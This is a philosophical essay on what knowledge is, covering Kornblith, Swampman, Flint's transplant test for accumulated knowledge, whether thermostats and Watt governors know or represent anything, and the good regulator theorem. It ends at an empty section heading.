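Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, also thinks that philosophers should study knowledge itself and not our concept of it, just as chemists study acids and not what people mean by "acid". For Kornblith, the relevant science is cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds. Its researchers describe ravens that distract a hawk to steal its egg, and piping plovers that lure predators away from their nests. A plover's beliefs and desires are enough to explain what it does on a particular occasion, whether or not the beliefs are true. But to explain why plovers have the cognitive abilities behind this behavior, researchers have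 to mention that the abilities tend to produce true beliefs, because otherwise they would not have helped plovers survive. Kornblith concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

Kornblith calls this a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* (Stephens, 2016) quotes passages in which he explains that its properties hold together because they reinforce one another. Reliable abilities produce true beliefs, which lead to behaviour that meets the animal's needs, and later generations still have the abilities because those needs were met.

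For Kornblith, knowledge explains why a species generally succeeds, but an individual plover can know where the fox is and still lose its chicks. The action-guidance definition instead makes the success of the particular action part of what knowledge is, so by that definition the plover did not know where the fox was.

Paul Roth, in a review also titled *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, objects that calling the ravens knowledgeable adds nothing to the observation that ravens take eggs when they can. He argues that truth enters the explanation only because Kornblith has defined reliability in terms of it. Roth also points out that reliable systems share no common physical property, so it is unclear what a scientist who discovered knowledge in an animal would have discovered. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), a Harvard course handout, makes the simpler objection that if reliably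 produced true belief provides the whole explanation, there is no need to call it knowledge. Stephens accepts the general approach, but argues that other sciences, particularly cognitive neuroscience, use the word "knowledge" differently and just as legitimately.

The handout also questions whether abilities that tend to produce truths are always the best for survival. This seems to me the most damaging point, because Millikan's own theory gives a reason for the doubt. A plover that took every shadow for a fox would usually be wrong but might raise more chicks than a careful one. Its alarm could still mean "fox", for the same reason that a beaver's splash means danger even when most splashes are false alarms. So a history of success can give a state its content without making the animal reliable, but Kornblith's account requires reliability.

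### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp colliding by coincidence to form an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and makes what sounds like conversation, and nobody notices a difference. But nothing selected his parts, and he has never learned anything. On a historical theory of function, his eyes are not for seeing, and so his brain states are not about anything.

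Suppose Swampman reaches for a cup of coffee and gets it. His movements depend on the state of his brain, and his hand closes on the cup because the cup is there, as the action-guidance definition requires. But he may lack a goal. If goals come from functions, he has none, so he can neither succeed nor know anything. If a goal is a target set in Flint's sense, he has one from the start, because he would reach again if someone moved the cup. We therefore can't use the definition to tell whether Swampman knows anything until we decide where goals come from.

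Millikan and Neander reply that Swampman has no thoughts and that our feeling to the contrary is a mistake. Neander points out that in nature nothing as intricate as an eye arises without selection, so we habitually see purpose in anything that looks like an eye. The habit misleads us about Swampman, a case that never happens. People in 1700 could likewise have imagined water that was not H2O, but they would have been imagining some other liquid. On this view, having thoughts depends on a certain kind of history, much as being someone's offspring does.

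Papineau takes a softer position. He allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says teleosemantics concerns what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that if a being could have thoughts without any history of selection, then having thoughts cannot consist in having such a history. The objection seems right, so the hard line that Swampman has no thoughts is more consistent, but it is difficult to accept. If Swampman is conscious and has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Defenders of the hard line must deny either that he is conscious or that a conscious sensation has to be about anything.

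Not everyone agrees that so strange a case can be set aside. Richmond argues in *What Really Lives in the Swamp* that outlandish thought experiments can teach us about science if we treat them as illustrations of how scientists reason, not as specimens of the thing under study. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining a trait's function without reference to its history. On his account, the function is roughly whatever the trait does that would help the organism survive and reproduce, so Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat. Critics have attacked this theory heavily.

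### Demski's version

Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, keeps the central idea of teleosemantics but drops the emphasis on biology. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski holds that the meaning of something is what it has been "optimized to reflect", whatever did the optimizing. This answers an objection to defining meaning by shared information. An accurate map and its coastline carry equal information about each other, but the map is about the coastline and not the reverse, because the mapmaker corrects the map to fit the coastline rather than changing the coastline to fit the map.

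A reader objected that nothing ever optimized Swampman's thoughts. Demski replies that "optimized" has two senses. A thing is historically optimized if some past process made it fit. It is structurally optimized if, whatever its past, we can predict its features well by assuming that it fits, just as we can predict a grandmaster's moves by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimized from the start, since he can find his way around as well as Davidson can.

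The structural sense, however, would give accidental writing a meaning. Gas particles pass through so many arrangements, in so much space, that somewhere they will briefly spell out "1+1=2". Demski doubts that we can exclude this case on the grounds that gas in general is best predicted as random. We need to be able to judge things one at a time, and we can predict the arrangement of that patch of gas at that moment very well by assuming that it is a true statement.

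The historical sense excludes both the gas and Swampman's first thoughts. But Demski suggests that Swampman's thoughts would soon gain meaning. As Swampman looks around, his brain corrects his thoughts to fit what he sees, which is optimization with a short history. The gas drifts apart before anything can correct it. Demski says that this answer is unavailable to theories that trace all meaning back to evolution. Shea, however, counts individual learning as a source of functions, so he could say much the same about Swampman after an hour or two.

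Demski regards the two senses as a choice, not a dilemma, and admits that the discussion is too loose for firm conclusions. One reader proposed that meaning requires a producer and a consumer that play the right causal roles now, whether or not anything selected them. This would allow meaning in Swampman, who has both, but not in the patch of gas, which has neither. The reader also saw a difficulty. The ordinary theory uses history to identify the consumer whose success matters. Without that history, several consumers might fit the same signal equally well, and each could give it a different meaning.

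## A physical test: move the system and see what fails

Millikan, Neander and Shea all have to work out what a state is about before they can say whether the system that has it knows anything. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint tries to avoid this step. An observer measures how well a machine performs, changes the world around it, and measures again, without having to open the machine and decide what its parts represent.

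### A tracker that can transmit only once

Flint starts with a computer that has a message for a satellite. It scans the sky for transmissions on certain radio frequencies and combines many noisy readings into an estimate of the satellite's position. It has only enough power to send the message once, so it has to locate the satellite before it transmits.

When the scan begins, the satellite's position makes little difference, because the computer has time to look and will probably find it. Just before transmitting, the computer has settled on one spot. The message will probably get through if the satellite is there, but it would be lost if something moved the satellite across the sky at that moment. In between, each reading narrows the range of satellite positions for which the computer will probably succeed.

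Flint calls this counter-intuitive, since we tend to think knowledge makes people more flexible. But the computer can't send its message without betting on a position. Flint suggests that accumulating knowledge may mean gradually committing to more specific ways the world could be.

The same seems true of much more general knowledge. Flint imagines someone who grows up in a community that bans all technology, leaves as a young adult, and struggles to find food, housing and health care until a stranger explains how to use a search engine. The newcomer now copes better in many different situations, but would cope worse than before in a world where search engines exist and give false answers. Flint points out that there are far more physical arrangements of the world in which search engines are wrong than in which they are right. The newcomer's prospects now depend on living in one of the relatively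 few where they are right.

### Three go-karts

Flint turns this observation into a test using go-karts. A computer drives the first one, using a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and planning its steering accordingly. Suppose we could freeze the world just as this kart enters a right turn and replace the turn with a left one. The kart would take the left turn badly, because it needs a few observations to register the change, and by then it has already begun to steer right. It would have done better if it had approached a left turn normally.

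The second kart drives straight ahead until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction, and carries on. Swapping the turn makes no difference to this kart because it would have driven into the wall of the left turn anyway. Flint isn't recommending this design for racing, since real turns don't change direction. If someone built a kart for a track that did change shape, some other swap could still make it fail, provided the kart acted on a model that took time to build up.

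The third kart also drives by bumping into walls, but it has many sensors and saves all their readings to a hard drive. It shares more information with the track than the kart that plans its turns, and Flint's earlier definitions failed on machines like it. It causes no trouble here, because it drives exactly as the second kart does and swapping the turn doesn't affect it either.

The general procedure, which Flint calls kidnapping the agent, is to leave a system in one environment for a while, move it to another, and compare how it does there with how it would have done if it had been there from the start. This is repeated for many environments similar to the original. The more the moved system systematically falls short, the more knowledge it had accumulated about its original environment.

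### Putting a number on it

Flint describes the test only in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Let e₁ to eₙ be the environments we try. Let F(e) be how well the system does in environment e if it starts there, and M(e) how well it does in e if we move it there after some time in its original environment. The system's score K is its average shortfall:

K = (1/n) × [ (F(e₁) − M(e₁)) + … + (F(eₙ) − M(eₙ)) ]

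Suppose the satellite can be in any of ten positions and is in position 3. A tracker that starts from scratch succeeds 95% of the time, wherever the satellite is. Once the tracker has locked on to position 3, it succeeds 95% of the time if the satellite is there and never if it is in one of the other nine positions. The shortfall is 0 percentage points in position 3 and 95 in each of the others, an average of 85.5 over the ten positions.

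The table gives the score for this tracker and for some others, using invented figures.

| Tracker | Fresh start, any position | Moved: satellite at 3 | Moved: satellite at 7 | Moved: each of the other eight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has only just begun to scan | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Is halfway through, and can sometimes still correct itself | 95% | 95% | 40% | 40% | 49.5 |
| Has locked on to 3 | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 85.5 |
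| Has locked on to 7 because of a rare stray reflection | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 85.5 |
| Has broken its transmitter during the scan | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95 |
| Never scans, picks a position at random, and happens to pick 3 | 9.5% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first three rows show what Flint had in mind, a score that rises as the tracker learns. The last row is also encouraging. The lucky tracker is just as committed to position 3 as the one that found the satellite by looking, but on a fresh start it would usually have guessed wrong. Its gain at position 3 cancels out its losses everywhere else.

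### What else gets a high score

The other two rows are a problem. A tracker that has locked on to the wrong position scores as high as one that has locked on to the right one, and a tracker that can no longer transmit scores higher than both. The formula gives high scores for commitment, whether or not the system is committed to anything true. Flint says accuracy follows if we have "made good choices" in designing the system, but doesn't make it part of the test. We could also require the system to do at least as well in its original environment as a fresh start would. This would exclude both faulty trackers, but it would also bring back the success condition of the action-guidance definition, which the transplant test alone doesn't include.

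Some systems that have learned nothing would still pass this test. A kart with no driver or computer gains speed as it rolls down a long, straight hill. The speed is an advantage there, but it sends the kart off the track at a sharp bend. The kart would have done better at the bend if it had started on a winding course, because it would never have gone so fast. Similarly, a long right-hand bend could jam a kart's steering to the right. The kart would then take right-hand bends very well and fail at left-hand ones, just like a kart that has worked out which way the track goes. If jammed steering counts as a crude kind of knowledge, then a shoe that has stretched to fit its owner's foot knows that foot, since it fits other people worse than it would have if they had worn it from the start.

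Comparing the system with a fresh start helps with a problem for Whyte's theory. Anna's belief about the cookies is not about the lock on the cupboard, but it was hard to explain why, because a locked cupboard would stop her getting them. If we move Anna to a kitchen where the cookies are in a drawer, she goes to the cupboard and does worse than if she had started fresh and looked around. If we move her to a kitchen where the cookies are locked away and looking around wouldn't help her open the lock, she does no worse than from a fresh start. So we can leave the lock out of what she had learned without first deciding what any state of her brain represents.

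The score also depends heavily on which environments we try. If we add ten with no satellite, the locked-on tracker's score halves, because a fresh start would fail there too. If we try only positions so close together that one transmission reaches them all, the score is zero. Flint asks for environments "similar to" the original, but similar in what way? Moving the search engine user to another town with good search engines would reveal nothing. To find out what this person has learned, we would have to try a town where search engines give false answers, and to think of that we would already need a fair idea of what there was to learn. The test also measures only what is particular to the original environment. A kart that learns how its own tires grip gets no credit for this, because it would have learned the same thing on any other track.

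### Commitment or freedom

The essay *Knowledge is Freedom* defines knowledge by the policies an agent could adopt, and so treats commitment very differently. Suppose an agent could push a red button whatever happens, or a green button whatever happens. It knows whether the sky is blue if it could also push the red button when the sky is blue and the green one when it isn't. More generally, an agent knows a fact if, for any policies it could adopt, it could also adopt one that switches between them according to that fact. By this definition, an agent can lose knowledge by committing in advance not to follow certain policies. *Knowledge is Freedom* calls this consequence weird.

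The disagreement with Flint is smaller than it looks. A tracker that can find the satellite anywhere does well from a fresh start because its policy is to aim wherever the satellite is. A tracker that guesses at random doesn't have this policy. The transplant test gives a high score only to a system that could have gone many ways and has since committed to one.

Under the definition in *Knowledge is Freedom*, an agent that can take only one action counts as knowing everything, because it has no policies to switch between. One commenter proposed fixing this by adding a requirement that the agent have some policy that treats the different cases differently. The essay also depends on what an agent "could" do, and admits confusion about what that means. Flint at least replaces "could" with something an experimenter might try.

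### The map that sank

Flint rejected the test because of an example in which a sailing ship's crew charts a coastline accurately, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the chart. Nobody's actions ever depend on the chart, so moving the system would not make anyone do worse at any task, and the test detects no knowledge. Flint thinks this can't be right, since we could have gone aboard and watched the crew draw an accurate map.

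This result assumes that drawing the chart is not itself a goal. If the goal is an accurate chart of one coast, moving the ship to a different coast halfway through the voyage would ruin the chart, which would join half of one coast to half of another. The crew would do worse than if it had started at the second coast, and the test would find knowledge after all. But the same would be true of the go-kart with the hard drive if its goal were a complete record of one track.

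Several readers of the essays replied. One, Pattern, commented under Flint's opening essay that the case didn't seem too problematic, since the ship was acquiring information and knowledge is often lost when its owner dies. Flint answered that, if knowledge requires action, the ship had none to lose. Flint would still say that the crew was accumulating knowledge if the ship were heading unawares into a storm certain to destroy it, so it doesn't help to say that the crew might have survived and used the chart. It would be hard to believe that the crew knew nothing when they could have told you where the harbor was. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with rats that learn their way around a maze before they have any reason to use what they have learned.

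Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, explained our reaction by our expectations about readers. We live among people who can read maps, so we class a map as knowledge before we have seen anyone use it. Steiner thought that anyone who tried to predict this classification from the positions of the map's atoms would run into odd exceptions unless they also modeled who was around to read it. This plausibly explains what we say about the ship, but it means giving up one of Flint's aims, because we could no longer determine what knowledge a region of space contains without also asking who is nearby.

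Another commenter tried to build the reader into the definition. Take a helmsman who is trying to reach a village on time, a map, and the coastline that the map shows. The helmsman is using the map's knowledge of the coast if four things are true:

1. Changing the map would change the steering.
2. With the map, the ship reaches the village from a wider range of circumstances than it would without it.
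3. Seeing the coast as well as the map would not widen this range much.
4. Seeing the coast without the map would widen it a lot.

The third and fourth conditions ensure that the map helps by standing in for the coast, not in some other way. To cover maps that nobody is using, the commenter suggested that a map contains knowledge for the helmsman if some small change, such as bringing it aboard, would lead the helmsman to use it. But a helmsman on the far side of the world, with no interest in this coast, would also need a different goal to use the map, and the commenter left that problem unsolved.

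The same commenter pointed out that whatever we say about the sunken map seems to apply to the go-kart's hard drive. We could take out the drive and find accurate readings, just as we could board the ship and find an accurate map. If it is strange to deny that the map is knowledge because nobody used it, then it is strange to deny it of the readings. The commenter thought that Flint had mixed up how much knowledge a thing contains with how easily a particular agent can get it out. On this view, the map and the hard drive both contain plenty of knowledge, but the go-kart is bad at getting it out of the drive because it never consults its own recordings.

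The records still differ in how much work a reader would have to do. Finding a bay on a chart takes very little, but finding a bend in the sensor readings requires calculating the shape of the track first. Finding the bay in ten thousand hours of film shot from passing ships would take even more work. An extreme case, described by a commenter under Flint's opening essay, is a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, which are scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original.

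Chloe Thompson, also commenting there, tried to make this exact by asking how much shorter the shortest program that outputs the coastline becomes if the program can consult the map. Thompson soon saw that this doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract, because a very short program can take an extremely long time to run. Counting the steps of the calculation instead would distinguish the chart from the film, but we would have to say which questions the reader wants to answer. We could learn the color of every boat in the harbor from the film but not from the chart, and the chart is more useful only to someone who wants to sail there.

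## Do thermostats know the temperature?

Unlike the chart on the sunken ship, which was accurate but guided nobody, an ordinary thermostat controls a boiler all winter. Yet few people would say that it knows anything.

The working part of an old-fashioned thermostat is a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. As the room cools, the strip bends until it touches an electrical contact, which completes a circuit and lights the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. If the dial were set to 20°C and the boiler lit and went out at exactly that temperature, it would switch on and off repeatedly. The thermostat therefore lights the boiler at 19°C, puts it out at 21°C, and leaves it as it was in between.

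Take a moment when the room is at 17°C and the boiler is burning. The thermostat seems to meet all three conditions of the action-guidance definition:

- Dependence: the boiler is burning because the strip is touching the contact. (A plain iron bar would warm and cool with the room just as reliably, but it would never close the switch.)
- Success: the burning brings the room back to the range that the owner wants.
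- Explanation: it does so because the room was cold. At 23°C, the same burning would have made things worse.

It was not luck either, since cold air bent the strip. If nothing ever breaks, the thermostat also knows something in Moses's much stricter sense. Whenever the switch is closed, the room is below 21°C, and whenever it is open, the room is above 19°C. At 20°C the switch could be open or closed. So if the thermostat knows anything, it knows that the room is on one side of a limit, not what the temperature is.

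Flint's transplant test gives a different result. If we carry the thermostat into a warmer room, the strip soon bends back, and from then on the thermostat works as well as if it had always hung there. It has not become specialized to the first room, so by this test it has almost no knowledge.

### A few beliefs, or none

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that thermostats have beliefs, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that doing this for a simple thermostat was legitimate but not very useful, since we can understand thermostats perfectly well without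 ascribing beliefs to them.

McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed it no beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heating is on. The thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. McCarthy preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to explain what a thing does and how its internal state changes, so he ascribed none to a stone. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, though they are far more complicated than thermostats.

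Talking about a thermostat's beliefs was more useful when something went wrong. McCarthy's house once got too hot upstairs, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither did; one of the controllers had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

McCarthy also disagrees with the action-guidance definition about broken thermostats. If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and the furnace, he would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone to fix it. Under the action-guidance definition it knows nothing, since no action depends on the strip any more. McCarthy argues that we may describe the device as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. That description depends on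 what the device is for, as does Millikan's treatment of the damaged pineal gland. We could revise the definition to agree with McCarthy by counting states that would guide action if the system were working properly.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defines a believer as anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in bulk with a strategy he calls the intentional stance. To use it, we work out what something ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act accordingly. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but it doesn't qualify as a believer, because we already knew that it would stay put. An engineer doesn't need the strategy to predict what a thermostat will do, so the thermostat may seem to have beliefs only in the eyes of people who don't understand its wiring. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to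 use the strategy, but whether it works is an objective fact.

Dennett granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs but argued that we attribute too much meaning to them. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different devices. Its own workings therefore support nothing more definite than "the A is too F", and its states are about this boiler only because somebody connected it to this boiler.

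Suppose we now give the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We also let it choose the fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device less suitable for controlling trains or tanks, until we can't imagine it working anywhere else. Dennett thinks it then has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He sees "no magic moment" between the thermostat and such a device, or between that device and us, only very large differences of degree.

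The burning succeeds because the room is cold, so the definition's explanation condition identifies a fact about the room. But we find that fact by tracing the connections outside the thermostat, and nothing inside it would be different if the strip were controlling a greenhouse.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) held that a theory is false if it implies that thermostats have beliefs. He was attacking "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats and asked readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. For Searle, the study of the mind begins with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He acknowledged that he was asserting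 this without argument, but added that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could not tell us what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, complained that Searle had misunderstood him. He meant that ascribing beliefs to a system is sometimes the best way to express what we know about it, not that telephones and light switches have beliefs. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with sets with one member or none, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be a poor one.

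Searle's list describes human beliefs, which are richer than anything the action-guidance definition requires. His point about tools is harder to answer. He thought we say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because we extend our own purposes to the things we make. The goal of a warm room is certainly the owner's, and the definition allows for this because a goal counts no matter who sets it. But it doesn't follow that any knowledge is the owner's too. An owner asleep upstairs may have no idea how cold the living room is, so if anything in the house knows, it is the thermostat.

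### Who wired the strip?

Fred Dretske had a reason for treating thermostats differently from animals. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he accepted that the strip represents the temperature, because manufacturers gave it the job of indicating it. He even found a rough counterpart to belief and desire. As *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains, an indicator registers the temperature of the room, but it turns on the furnace only if the room is colder than the desired temperature. But for behaviour to be an action, governed by thought, Dretske also required learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the requirement as three conditions:

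1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at pellets of various colours and finds that the red ones taste good. Red pellets already put its visual system into a particular state, and with practice this state comes to trigger pecking because it goes with red pellets. A thermostat has a strip that indicates the temperature, but it doesn't learn how to respond to it. Its designers chose the strip because of what it indicates, and they did so before the thermostat was installed. Nothing that happens in the room will change which way the switch works.

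Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin considers the simple reply that we would otherwise have to count thermostats and plants as agents. Dretske's examples included the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, presumably because some internal state tracks the season. Butlin finds the reply unsatisfying, and it does seem to assume that thermostats and plants aren't agents. A better reply might be that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. Butlin grants the learning requirement for the sake of argument, but argues that too many things would still count as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort images into a thousand categories, meets all three conditions. After training, some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and the program has learned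 to answer "panda" because of that correlation, but Butlin doesn't think it pursues any goal.

### The Watt governor

A thermostat has a switch with two positions, which we can match with two facts about the room. James Watt's governor for steam engines, which *The Watt Governor* (Leine, 2004) dates to 1787, has no such switch. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine runs faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

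The governor seems to meet the three conditions as easily as the thermostat. The valve depends on the angle of the arms, the engine keeps a steady speed, and a particular closing of the valve works because the engine was running too fast. But in 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor represents nothing, and offered it as a model for how minds might work. He contrasted Watt's governor, which takes no measurements and performs no calculations, with an imaginary computerised one that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates an adjustment, moves the valve and starts again.

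In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel argues that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The two philosophers roughly agree that a representation stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel adds that something must use the representation. He cites a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell, in which a symbol designates a thing for a process if the process, when it takes in the symbol, behaves in a way that depends on the thing. This definition is close to the dependence condition.

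Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and concluded that the idea of representation adds nothing. Bechtel replies that these explanations describe a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle changes with the speed and can move the valve. Anyone explaining the governor to a puzzled listener would begin by saying that the arms show how fast the engine is going. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but says that the angle represents the speed because the valve also uses it.

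Van Gelder went on to deny that there is a proper correlation in the first place. The arms obey an equation that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell in 1868:

φ″ = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − rφ′

Here φ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, φ′ and φ″ are its rate of change and its acceleration, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is friction. If the engine runs steadily for long enough, the arms stop moving, so φ′ and φ″ are zero and the equation reduces to:

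cos φ = g / (l(nω)²)

Each steady speed has its own arm angle. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees if the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees if it turns 60 times. If the engine suddenly speeds up from 50 to 60, the arms take time to rise. As they pass 50 degrees, their angle matches a slower steady speed than the engine's current one, and the valve is already responding to that angle.

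Bechtel replies that a representation can be wrong. Any effect lags behind its cause, and nobody thinks that this prevents effects from representing causes. He extends Millikan's point about false alarms to a radiation alarm that has never given a true alarm because there has never been a leak.

Van Gelder thought his strongest argument was that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continually determine each other. The engine moves the arms while the arms control the engine, and he held that the idea of one thing representing another is too simple to describe this. Bechtel disagrees, arguing that the angle can stand in for the speed and also help to change it.

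Bechtel's argument seems stronger to me, but only because so little is needed for one thing to stand in for another. The float in a toilet cistern stands in for the water level in the same way. Even van Gelder and a colleague, Robert Port, allowed that systems of this kind can store knowledge and act on it. Bechtel suspects that their side really objects to the idea of sentence-like representations in the head, which nobody claims to find in a governor.

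### Living with simple cases

One could accept, with McCarthy, that thermostats and governors know a little. The definition would then need no changes and would treat simple and complicated cases alike. But merely saying that a machine knows things would tell us very little. To find out whether a robot vacuum had learned human psychology, someone would have to sort through everything it knows in the way a thermostat does, such as the charge in its battery.

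Dennett's differences of degree would let us say that the vacuum knows far more than the thermostat, but we would need a way to measure the difference. Counting bits doesn't work, because a wall thermometer with sixteen equally likely readings carries four bits and controls nothing, while the thermostat's switch carries at most one. Dennett's discussion suggests asking how many other jobs a mechanism could do if we connected it to different things, with fewer jobs meaning richer content. This fits his examples well, but nobody could list all the jobs, and Dennett doesn't offer a scale.

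The remaining option is to add a requirement that thermostats fail. The main candidates are:

- Learning. The state must guide action because the system has learned to use it, as Dretske required. Thermostats and governors fail, but so do animals that act on instinct alone.
- Several uses. The same state must be able to guide different actions, or serve different goals. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for something like this. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers them all, so it helps to say that the animal wants food. A single mechanism explains everything that a thermostat does.
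- The possibility of error. The system must be able to get into the state when the fact does not hold. Bechtel considers this essential to representation.

A thermostat may meet the requirement about error. McCarthy's candle heats the air around the strip, so the thermostat turns off the furnace in a cold room. This is a mistake if the strip's job is to track the temperature of the room, but not if its job is to track only the air that touches it. Dretske had the same doubt about the bacteria and the bar magnet. For a thermostat, we can ask the manufacturer what the strip is meant to track.

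## Does good control require a model?

Arguments about what a thermostat knows would be easier to settle with a proof that nothing can control a room well without containing a model of it, because a machine's success would then show that it had some knowledge. Conant and Ashby (1970) seemed to supply that proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They concluded that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system has to model it. They added that the brain must model its environment, since it regulates the body for survival.

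### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, each with a fixed probability, and a regulator that acts on it. The regulator's action *a* and the system's state *s* together determine an outcome, o(a, s). They describe a regulator by the probability that it takes each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby first describe regulation as keeping outcomes within a set of good ones, such as the shots that hit a hunter's pheasant. For the theorem, however, they count a regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

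H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes. The entropy is zero if one outcome is certain, and one bit if there are only two outcomes and they are equally likely.

Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. On a cold day a room is comfortable with the heater on and chilly with it off. On a mild day it is comfortable with the heater off and too hot with it on. A regulator that leaves the heater off on mild days and turns it on at random on half of the cold ones keeps the room comfortable three-quarters of the time and chilly the rest, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If the regulator instead turns the heater on every cold day, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

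The theorem concerns the simplest of the most successful regulators, meaning those that don't choose at random when they have no need to. Their action is always a function of the system's state, a = h(s). The proof is short:

1. Take a regulator with the lowest possible entropy. Suppose that in some state it sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂.
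2. Suppose that z₁ is at least as probable overall as z₂. Change the regulator so that, in this state, it takes the first action whenever it would have taken the second. Some of the probability of z₂ then moves to z₁.
3. Making the larger of two probabilities larger and the smaller one smaller always lowers the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so there can be no such state.
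4. In each state, then, all the actions that the regulator takes lead to the same outcome. Pick one of them and drop the rest. The outcomes stay the same, and the regulator now takes exactly one action in each state.

### Why the title claims too much

A model of something usually lets us work out facts about that thing. In the good regulator theorem, we instead work out the regulator's action from the system's state. Many states, perhaps all, may lead to the same action. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem. Suppose a cellar is so deep that it stays at 12°C whatever the weather, and its cooling unit is never switched on. The outcome has zero entropy and the unit's action is a constant function of the weather, so the unit is a model of the weather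 by Conant and Ashby's definition.

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, said in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematical paper he had seen. Conant and Ashby let the regulator's action depend directly on the system's state, so the regulator has perfect information and never has to work anything out. A device that copied its input to its output would count as a model. The mathematical physicist John Baez got stuck on the paper in 2016 and published his own guess at its essential point.

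The title also refers to "every" good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call the others unnecessarily complex. The word "good" is also a problem, because the theorem defines it by low entropy in the outcome, even if the outcome is undesirable. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C). The outcome is almost certain, so its entropy is very low, but the room is uninhabitable.

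The theorem may not even apply to a real thermostat. In a comment on Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway objected that a thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not the weather that disturbs it. Its action affects the room and the room affects its next action, but the theorem's diagram has no loops. Harwood suggested treating each moment as a separate step and chaining the steps together, but Kennaway thought this only hides the loop.

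It is still true that if no single action has a good outcome in both of two states, a regulator that succeeds in both must act differently in them. Wentworth shows that further conditions, including limits on how much information the regulator can store, can force it to keep a real model, but these conditions apply to systems that face many different tasks.

### Two ways to heat a house

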